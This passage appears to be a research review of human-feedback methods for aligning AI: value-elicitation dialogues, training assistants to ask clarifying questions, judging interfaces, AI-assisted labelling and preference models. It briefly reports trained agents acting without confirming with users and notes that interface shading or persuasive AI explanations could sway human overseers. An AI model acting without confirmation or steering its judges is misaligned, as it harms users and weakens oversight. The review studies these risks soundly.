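People can usually say whether they want to read an article, but they may never have worked out exactly what they mean by a word like "respectful". *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a system called *Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment*, which asks questions meant to help people work out what they mean by such words, as well as report views they already have.

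In the main example, a simulated agent picks apples on a small grid, where it and three other agents each own an orchard. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the agent into groups of similar behaviour and shows the person a typical recording from each. The person explains in a few sentences whether the agent behaved respectfully. A language model then guesses what the person is basing these judgments on, perhaps whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the agent picks up litter. The person responds and can revise their earlier explanations.

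The system next asks about new recordings that are hard for it to classify. It identifies these by comparing the probabilities a language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new recordings, so the conversation serves as a personal reward model.

Blair and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 21 people defined respectful behaviour on the grid. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases. The researchers trained small neural networks on 30 of these and used the other 20 for testing. The first study's scores give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.

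| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective discussion | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average time for the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Estimated time to label 30 cases | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

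The labelling times are estimated from how long people took to label all 50 cases. The networks in the table received the cases as structured data. In the car study, a network that learned from images scored 67% with one person's labels and 77% with everyone's.

People disagreed widely about respect. They mentioned 12 different considerations, and only two of the 21 participants used exactly the same set. This helps explain why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, even though it had 630 labels. People agreed more about the car, and in that case the shared network did almost as well as the personal ones.

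The system learned from few examples, but it took up a lot of each person's time. In the car study, about seven minutes of labelling produced a better model than an 18-minute conversation. The conversation was worthwhile when the subject was respect, because opinions varied and 30 labels were too few to train a good network for each person.

It is hard to tell how much the reflective discussion itself contributed. In the 2024 version of the study, the model without the discussion received only people's first explanations, so it also lacked information from later in the conversation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a comparison that included the later examples and left out only the discussion. The two versions also report different underlying models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5.

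### Training a model to ask, and to stop

GATE, OPEN and Blair and colleagues' system all use language models that nobody had trained to question people. Developers can also train this skill directly, but they need a way to score a question. One option is the *value of information*, the improvement in the final result that a question can be expected to bring:

value of a question = expected score of the best result after hearing the answer − expected score of the best result now

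This differs from information gain. Suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture advertisement. The assistant doesn't know whether the table should be oak or pine, or whether the family is eating toast or cereal, and each option is equally likely. The answer to either question would provide 1 bit of information. But if the right table is worth 0.8 of the total score and the right food is worth 0.2, asking about the table raises the expected score by 0.4, while asking about the food raises it by 0.1.

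Training a model this way takes many thousands of conversations, so developers have language models play the users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. STaR-GATE (2024) selects simulated conversations that make an ideal final answer more likely. CollabLLM (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards the model for task success, efficiency and engagement. Its developers also tested it on writing tasks with real people.

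Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about images before generating them. They started from very detailed image descriptions, so the right answers were known in advance:

1. A language model splits a description into separate details. Each detail has a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check, such as whether the car is red.
2. The software hides some of the details, favouring important ones, and a language model rewrites the rest as a short request.
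3. The assistant sees only the request and questions a simulated user, who knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about.
4. After each answer, the assistant decides whether to ask another question. The simulated user may also run out of patience.
5. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge model checks which hidden details it contains.

The reward is the share of the hidden information that the assistant recovered:

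reward = (total weight of the hidden details recovered) / (total weight of all the hidden details)

For each request, the assistant has several conversations, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring ones more likely. The number of hidden details varies, so always asking the same number of questions works poorly. The assistant also can't tell how patient the user is, so it does better by asking the important questions early.

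The researchers then tested a trained 8-billion-parameter model with 76 people in 456 sessions. Participants tried to get the assistant to produce an image that matched a reference picture. The trained model produced significantly closer matches than the untrained one, with significantly fewer questions and less total time. This preregistered test is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But participants had a target picture in front of them, so the study didn't test whether the assistant could help someone who was still unsure what they wanted.

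It also provides limited evidence that the assistant learned to find the most valuable questions. Scores were almost the same whether hidden details were counted equally or weighted by importance, with a correlation of at least 0.985. The assistant clearly learned to recover more of the missing details, but it may not have learned which ones matter most.

Training also depends on the simulated user giving sensible answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much information the answer provides, so a good question can earn a low or even negative reward if the answer contradicts what the simulated user is supposed to want. In one test, assistants trained with GPT-4o as the user asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests. The figure was 86% with a 7-billion-parameter model as the user, but it fell to 46% with a 3-billion-parameter model,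 and the final answers were worse too.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions as various invented characters to see whether the methods would rank in the same order as with real participants. They generally did for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions. Simulated users are easiest to trust when someone can write down the goal in advance, as with a detailed picture. People may be harder to simulate when they are still working out what they think, for example about stealing bread, because they can't yet describe their view.

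An assistant can also learn to ask too little. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained tool-using agents with simulated users who leave out part of what they need. After training, the agents sometimes acted without asking the user to confirm. The paper warns that this could harm people in real use, particularly those with little technical experience, who tend to describe their needs less completely. Rewarding agents for the final outcome could encourage this if their guesses are usually right, because an occasional serious mistake barely lowers the average reward.

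### How questions affect the person answering

Answering questions may also change people's preferences. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing the final judgments of people who had answered GATE's questions with the judgments of people who had written paragraphs instead. A similar share of each group said yes to each test item, so Li and colleagues concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences.

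This is reassuring, but with 20 to 30 people per method on each task, a small shift would be hard to detect. Even large effects could cancel out in the averages if some people became stricter and others more lenient. The conversations also lasted only five minutes.

When Blair and colleagues interviewed participants, several said that their definition of respect had developed during the activity, partly because of the recordings they saw and partly because of the system's suggestions. This was one of the system's aims, but it makes the higher accuracy harder to interpret, because people labelled the test cases after the conversation. The conversation may have given the model better information about each person's views, or it may have encouraged people to judge by considerations the model had proposed, which would make their judgments easier to predict. Asking people to judge the same cases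 before and after the conversation would help separate these explanations, but neither study did so.

Questions can also affect how carefully people check the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half the participants two questions before answering, and answered the rest straight away.

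The software assembled each answer from paragraphs that language models had written in advance and the researchers had checked. Two of the three answers each person saw contained a planted mistake that broke a requirement still visible on the screen. For example, one task was to buy a smart lock and have it installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person would rather install it themselves or hire someone. If they preferred to install it themselves, the flawed answer recommended a lock they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive and so miss the deadline.

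| | No questions | After questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Flawed answers where the person pointed out the mistake | 38% | 30% | No |
| Flawed answers where the person later said they had noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% | No |
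| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

After answering questions, people felt better understood and more satisfied, though they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They also spent less time on its answers, even when those answers were correct. The timer started when the answer arrived, so it excluded time spent on the questions. Some of the difference may be harmless, because people who had already thought about the options could read the answer faster.

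People who answered questions may have accepted more flawed answers because they were less vigilant, or because the recommendations matched their choices. For everyone else, the software chose between the options at random, so someone might have rejected a flawed answer because they didn't want to install a lock themselves, without noticing that the lock would arrive late. People requested changes based on personal preference to 11% of answers when the assistant asked questions first, compared with 19% when it didn't.

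People's ability to tell good answers from bad ones doesn't seem to have changed much either. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than flawed ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. The questions made people more likely to accept answers, whether correct or flawed. They may also have made people miss more mistakes, but the differences on those measures were too small for a study of this size to confirm.

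The evidence is stronger that people paid less attention to topics the assistant had already asked about. People who answered questions pointed out 23% of the mistakes on those topics and 37% of the mistakes elsewhere. They also accepted 60% of the flawed answers unchanged when the mistake was on one of those topics, and 43% when it was not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about a topic may make it feel settled. They add that those parts of the assistant's answer also matched people's stated preferences, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of people getting what they wanted.

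These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding. Li and colleagues measured what people wanted, while Zheng and colleagues measured how carefully people checked what they got. Someone could keep the same preferences throughout a conversation and still check the result less carefully.

Because the researchers planted the mistakes, their study can't show whether questions improve or worsen outcomes overall. In real use, a good question may prevent mistakes by giving the assistant information it lacked. If people accepted flawed answers at the same rates as in the study (52% with questions and 39% without), questions would need to reduce the number of flawed answers by at least a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them than before. The assistants that Pranav M R and colleagues trained might achieve that for missing details, but their study wasn't designed to measure it.

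The effect could also be different when more is at stake, since participants were making imaginary decisions for a small fee. They could find the mistakes by comparing the answer with a short list. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found this kind of mistake, but only one found a factual error that required checking a source.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer that draw on the user's replies, since people may be less likely to check those parts themselves. An assistant could also ask the user to compare the finished answer with their original requirements. The researchers didn't test either idea, and the second would take some of the time people had saved.

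## Interfaces that make judging easier

Long answers are harder to compare than short ones because the judge has to remember the first answer while reading the second, work out which parts deal with the same point, and decide how much each difference matters. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *DxHF* that readers may skip parts, forget what they read, or fail to match up the corresponding parts.

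A judge may miss a false claim partway through a response, or hurry because the job pays by the task. Judges may also rely on something visible at a glance, such as length or tidy formatting. Missed claims and haste mostly produce random mistakes, which average out over many labels, but the errors from a shared reliance on length do not.

Researchers judge an interface mainly by four measures. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a known answer. Consistency is how often one person gives the same label when shown the same pair of answers twice, and agreement is how often different people give the same label. The fourth measure is time per label, which determines the cost. Consistency and agreement can be measured without knowing the right answer, but they don't reveal a bias that all the judges share. For example, judges who always choose the longer answer would score perfectly on both.

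### Splitting answers into claims

Shi and colleagues' interface, DxHF, replaces the two blocks of text with two lists of short claims:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping the original words where it can. A sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims.
2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the user's question. The interface prints less relevant claims in paler grey.
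3. The software draws lines between claims in the two lists that have similar meanings and labels each line with a keyword.
4. The judge can hover over a claim to highlight its counterparts, sort the lists by relevance, or fold them away and read the original answers.

The main study had 160 participants, all native English speakers. Each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display, choosing the more helpful answer and rating their certainty. Half started with each interface. A choice counted as correct if it matched the existing label in Anthropic's public collection of human judgments.

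Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary display and 66.3% with DxHF, a statistically significant difference, though people took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. Less certain judges benefited most. When Shi and colleagues excluded judges who had given the top certainty rating, accuracy among the remaining 138 rose by 6.4 percentage points. An earlier simulation with AI judges had also suggested that claim-splitting helps most when judges choose erratically.

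If mistakes are random, DxHF's 4.7-point gain in accuracy, from 61.6% to 66.3%, about doubles the information each label provides about the correct choice, from 0.039 bits to 0.078. DxHF adds 18 seconds to each comparison, so it provides more information per second whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds.

However, "accuracy" here means agreement with earlier crowd workers, who may have made the same mistakes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only 63% between people on data of this kind. The DxHF study also used just ten pairs of answers, so although 160 participants give a good estimate of how DxHF performs on those pairs, they give a poor estimate of how it performs on others. Shi and colleagues also excluded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, to keep a preference for length from affecting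 the results, so the study can't show whether DxHF makes people rely less on length.

A follow-up with 36 people tested which features mattered. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the shading. Each version received 108 judgments, so removing the links lost one correct answer and removing the shading lost four. Participants still rated the full version most useful.

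The shading also lets an AI model influence the verdict, because a judge may skip a false claim that the model has faded. One participant warned that the claims could be misleading unless people also read the whole text. Shi and colleagues say DxHF suits factual and practical answers but is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

### The interface as a design problem

To find out which form of feedback people handle best, researchers need an interface that offers several. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test bed for such studies. People watch recordings of a simulated agent and can rate them with a slider, drag them into order, correct a single action, demonstrate a better sequence or brush over the part of the picture that matters. The software converts every response into a common format, records details such as the time, and passes it to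 a reward model.

Experimenters can switch each form of feedback on or off and change how the software picks recordings. They can also show a recording again later to check whether a person's feedback is consistent, or mix in cases with a known reward to recalibrate the learner's estimate of that person's reliability. Metz and colleagues expected reliability to depend on the form of feedback, the task, the person's knowledge, the effort involved and how far training had progressed. They had not yet run a large user study. Two years later, the same group's comparison of six forms of feedback still used programs rather than people.

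In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that researchers too often treat the interface as an implementation detail. Shi divides interface design into five decisions: which outputs to sample, how to transform them into something readable, how to display them, how people can explore them, and what feedback to record. Shi uses these decisions to compare six interfaces but runs no new experiment.

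The six interfaces differ much more in what people see than in what the model receives, because all of them end up giving it pairwise comparisons. One arranges robot behaviours in a circular chart so that people can compare whole groups, and another lets people circle clusters of situations and rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time.

### When an AI helps with the judging

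An AI model can do more of the work by critiquing each answer, highlighting passages that may be wrong, or suggesting a label for the person to accept or change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people given a persuasive explanation with the answer may defer to the AI every time, which would defeat the purpose of involving them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on fact-checking. They built an AI checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict with a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote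 of several people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then drew ten groups of about 72 raters from the same pool and spread those who had already taken part evenly across the groups. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows results for four of these groups on the 280 difficult sentences. Raters working alone were right 71.3% of the time on the sentences the checker judged correctly.

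| What people saw | Effect when the checker was right | Effect when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Accuracy rose to 79.3% | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell significantly |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

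Quoted evidence was the only aid that significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The fuller output helped people most when it was right but misled them most when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, evidence no longer helped. People working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence levels made raters significantly less accurate. This casts doubt on Jain and colleagues' best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3% when people with evidence handled the difficult sentences. They compared it with the 89.3% from the first round, when raters had less practice. In the last round, overall accuracy was 90.3% when people handled those sentences without help.

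Critiques have a similar record. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques, found that the model outperformed individual people, but that a person and the model together did no better than the model alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for the same benefit on harder and more varied questions, including ones on expert knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. People saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so their lead was less than one of the 122 test questions.

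Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller ones, gave people the ones the AI was unsure about, and had the AI combine the answers. This added 25 points on questions about long texts but nothing on deception. They suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. DxHF's claim lists could have the same weakness.

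People may accept wrong suggested labels because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing can take work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 2,784 people checked suggested carbon-emission figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits did.

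None of these three experiments tested highlighted errors. Highlights could help judges find errors faster, but they could also make judges trust the unmarked text too much. People similarly checked less carefully after answering an assistant's questions.

### A label as a survey answer

Even a careful judge with a good display may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that a label is a measurement, like an answer to an opinion poll, and can go wrong in the same ways. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and they interpret the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Metz and colleagues, in their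 survey of human feedback, also treat each response as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, the interface and the model.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the assistant offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

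Only the wording of the requests varied, so this doesn't show what happens when the instructions to annotators change. Technical phrasing may also have hidden the danger from people who would have agreed about it had they understood. Ghafouri and colleagues cite general survey research finding that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the pattern of answers. They also cite experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher.

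Broukhim and colleagues provide more direct evidence on order and presentation. They had 94 people rate pairs of AI answers to 100 prompts, with half the participants reading the answers and half hearing them. Both groups gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second and to longer answers, though length mattered more to readers. The two groups' average ratings favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. The groups agreed more often on pairs with a clear winner, so many of their disagreements were probably over near-ties.

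Averaging helps with the random part. If one person's ratings have reliability r, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect, then the average of k people's ratings has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The reliability of a single reader's ratings was 0.24. Averaging three readers' ratings would raise it to about 0.49, and averaging nearly nine, as the study did, raised it to 0.74. Averaging can't remove a shared preference for the second answer, but showing each answer first half the time can keep that preference from favouring either answer. Because presentation affects people's judgements, designers can also word questions so that the responses better fit the learner's preference model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

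Dropping inconsistent annotators is riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with the harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests, because the more consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful. They conclude that inconsistency biases the combined ratings towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look consistent whatever they think, so the filter may have partly selected people who use the top of the scale. They also propose repeating a few items for each annotator, which is an easy way to find unreliable questions without deciding whose opinions to discard.

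### From better labels to better models

The experiments with DxHF and with AI help measured people's judgments but did not test models trained on them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency improves a reward model. How much a model gains probably depends on which errors an interface removes. Removing random errors reduces the number of labels needed, so a developer could get much the same result by buying more labels. Removing an error that most judges share can change what the model learns.

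An aid can also make individual labels more accurate but the dataset worse. Suppose five people each judge correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person becomes five points more accurate, but the majority vote drops to 75%. A reward model trained on their labels would learn the AI's mistakes as if they were human preferences. The five people would also agree perfectly, and Beck and colleagues warn that studies of suggested labels often measure quality by agreement. In Jain and colleagues' work, people who saw only evidence still made partly independent mistakes. On the difficult sentences, they were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote.

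The interface can also affect training in less obvious ways. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. Shi recounts that InstructGPT's developers had to process all the comparisons from a prompt together, because they overlapped and processing them separately encouraged overfitting. Counting comparisons per hour would have overstated how productive the ranking screen was.

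In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of annotators the same pairs and the same number of paid hours, but one group would use the ordinary display and the other would use the new tool. The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's labels, train a language model against each reward model, and have people who had used neither interface judge the results. Some pairs would need to contain a long wrong answer and a short right one. Shi and colleagues largely excluded such pairs by limiting length differences.

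## Matching how people teach to how the learner interprets them

A clear display helps people judge accurately, but a learner can still misinterpret an accurate judgment if its model of what the person was judging is wrong. Someone comparing two clips of a delivery van may prefer the one in which the van earned more, or the one in which it made better decisions. The learner receives only the person's choice, so the reward it infers depends on the rule it assumes the person followed.

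Developers can narrow this gap by changing the learner's preference model to fit people, or by teaching people to answer in the way the model already describes.

### One choice, two conclusions

Most learners assume that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the total reward collected during the clip. The main alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible play. When chance plays no part,

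regret = best possible score from the start − (reward collected in the clip + best score still possible from where it ends)

The logistic rule can use either partial return or regret. The clip with the higher partial return, or the lower regret, is then the more likely choice.

Suppose the van loses 1 point with every move, gains 1 point for collecting a coin, which then disappears, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. The goal is 10 moves away, so the best possible score is 40. In one clip, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects the coin, while in the other it makes three moves towards the goal.

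| | Away from the goal, with the coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 13 | 7 |
| Best score still possible | 37 | 43 |
| Best final total | 35 | 40 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

A person who judges by partial return picks the clip with the coin 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks the other clip more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose the learner knows everything except the value of the coin, and the person picks the clip that heads for the goal. If the learner assumes partial return, the penalties for moving cancel out because both clips have three moves. Only the coin can then explain the choice, so the learner concludes that coins are probably bad. Ten such choices would favour a value of −1 over the true value of +1 by odds of about 22,000 to 1. A learner that assumes regret concludes only that the coin is probably worth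 less than 6, the total penalty for driving three moves the wrong way and three moves back.

The two rules agree when both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over, because nothing can be gained or lost after the clips end. They can disagree when people judge part of a longer task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for language models as training moves to tasks with many steps. For example, an AI agent that has spent ten minutes reading the right files hasn't produced anything yet, but a programmer might think it is doing well.

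### Three ways to change how people answer

In a 2025 paper, revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people's answers to follow a chosen rule. In their task, a van drove around a grid, earning 50 points for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The researchers taught participants these values but hid them from the learner. Participants then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

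The researchers tried three methods:

- **Showing the quantity.** Each clip appeared with its partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the number.
- **Training.** Participants practised calculating one of the quantities and labelled six pairs without guidance. They then learned to choose by that quantity, and labelled 12 more pairs with feedback on each.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

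The first method requires knowing the true reward, which the learner is trying to find, so it can only show that people respond to this kind of influence. The other two can be used in practice.

The table gives the share of choices that the target rule predicted correctly. The last column compares how often the learned reward led to near-perfect driving, defined as more than 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made this comparison from graphs, without a statistical test.

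| Method | Target rule | People (method / control) | Choices that fit the rule (control → method) | Significant? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
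| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect, but the groups did not answer the same mix of questions. Some pairs compared a clip in which the van's journey ended with one in which it was still driving. These made up 46% of the pairs for the partial-return group and 41% for the regret group, but only 21% for the control group. Such pairs often have an obvious winner that both rules predict, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement. This problem doesn't affect the other two methods, because all the groups within each experiment judged the same pairs.

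Training also worked, at least on the task people had trained on. But the control group said which path they preferred, while the trained groups said which path had the "highest score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of asking people to do a calculation.

### Why better-behaved labels produced a worse reward

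People trained in partial return followed the rule well, but a learner that assumed the same rule did worse with their labels than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which compared three-move clips. If a learner adds 2 to the reward for every move, each clip gains 6 points and the predicted choices stay the same. But in the earlier example, each move would then earn 1 point instead of losing 1, and the van would score highest by driving around forever.

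To rule this out, the learner needs pairs in which one clip ends sooner than the other. An earlier study had chosen such pairs by hand. In the training experiment, the researchers generated the clips from random moves, and one clip ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs. When they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the goal early, with labels calculated from the true reward, the partial-return learner learned to drive near-perfectly more often at every dataset size. This supports their explanation, but the added labels were also free of human error, which may have helped.

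More surprisingly, the partial-return learner did well with labels from people trained to judge by regret. The researchers point to earlier work showing that a learner with this mismatch can learn how far each move falls short of the best one. That is enough to drive well, even though it isn't the reward function.

### When training doesn't carry over

Labellers will rarely train on the task they later judge, since a developer who could calculate the right answers for that task wouldn't need the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the van task and then asked them about a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not.

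The researchers suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group, and felt less able to work out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). There was also less room for improvement, because 72.9% of the control group's choices already fitted regret. The learned reward still improved with the regret group's labels, even though those labels fitted the rule no better than the control group's. This improvement may be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

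Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but it shifted people significantly only towards partial return. The researchers also tried it in a world where tunnels took the van to a random place, so a good decision can turn out badly. For example, entering a tunnel may be the right choice for a van far from its goal, even if the van comes out further away. Regret counts this as a good choice, while a third rule, *change in expected return*, counts it as a bad result because the van's prospects got worse.

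Neither question written for that world significantly shifted people's choices towards its target. The question about decision-making lowered the share of choices that fitted regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. The question meant to encourage the third rule, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made people's choices significantly more likely under regret instead. Developers would therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

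All these results come from people who passed a comprehension test. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the first rewording experiment and 19 of the 49 in the training experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group, nine of 19 from the partial-return group and only one of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in ability, which weakens the comparison. The significance tests also treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence on the results.

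Training roughly doubled the time people needed. The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour and paid $7.50 with training and $3.75 without, which implies about 30 and 15 minutes. The extra 15 minutes is a lot for 50 labels but trivial for someone who will be labelling for weeks.

Changing the learner may be the better option. In all four experiments that involved no chance, the control group's choices fitted regret better than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. But regret is harder to compute. A partial-return learner only adds up rewards, while a regret learner must re-estimate the best possible play each time it revises the reward. Using regret also assumes that people can recognise the best play, and the researchers deliberately designed a world where bad driving is obvious but the best route often isn't.

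### Demonstrations meant as lessons

So far, the teacher has judged or performed while the learner watched. A teacher who wants the learner to succeed might instead adjust the performance to make it easier to learn from. For example, a driving instructor may brake earlier and more gently than usual so that the pupil notices the braking point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function, so both benefit when the person teaches it to the robot. Suppose the person gives a demonstration and the robot then acts alone. If the payoff depends only on how well the robot does, the best demonstration is the most informative one, even if it isn't the best performance of the task.

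*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A person can reach their destination equally well by either route. If walking on the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who just does the task, takes each route half the time. A *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach, always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement.

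Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that the grass is off limits at two-thirds, because a literal person always takes the pavement when the grass is off limits and half the time when it isn't. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

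People change their demonstrations when they are teaching. Milli and Dragan describe an experiment from *Showing versus doing*, a 2016 paper by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved around a grid. The grid had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Stepping on each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points as a bonus.

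The people who were teaching tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles several times. These detours didn't help them reach the goal, but they showed which colours were safe. Safe tiles carried no penalty, and people might teach less thoroughly if each extra step cost them money or took effort.

### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

A robot that expects lessons can learn more from each demonstration, but it will read too much into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. In the grass example, a literal person who is allowed on the grass takes the pavement half the time. A robot that expects a lesson will then be certain that the person isn't allowed on the grass, and later evidence can't correct it because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Taking a teacher literally is a milder mistake, because the robot still reaches the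 right conclusion, but with less confidence than it could have had.

Milli and Dragan proved that this holds in general. In any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, the possible combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot takes them literally.
3. The person acts literally, and the robot takes them literally.
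4. The person acts literally, and the robot expects teaching.

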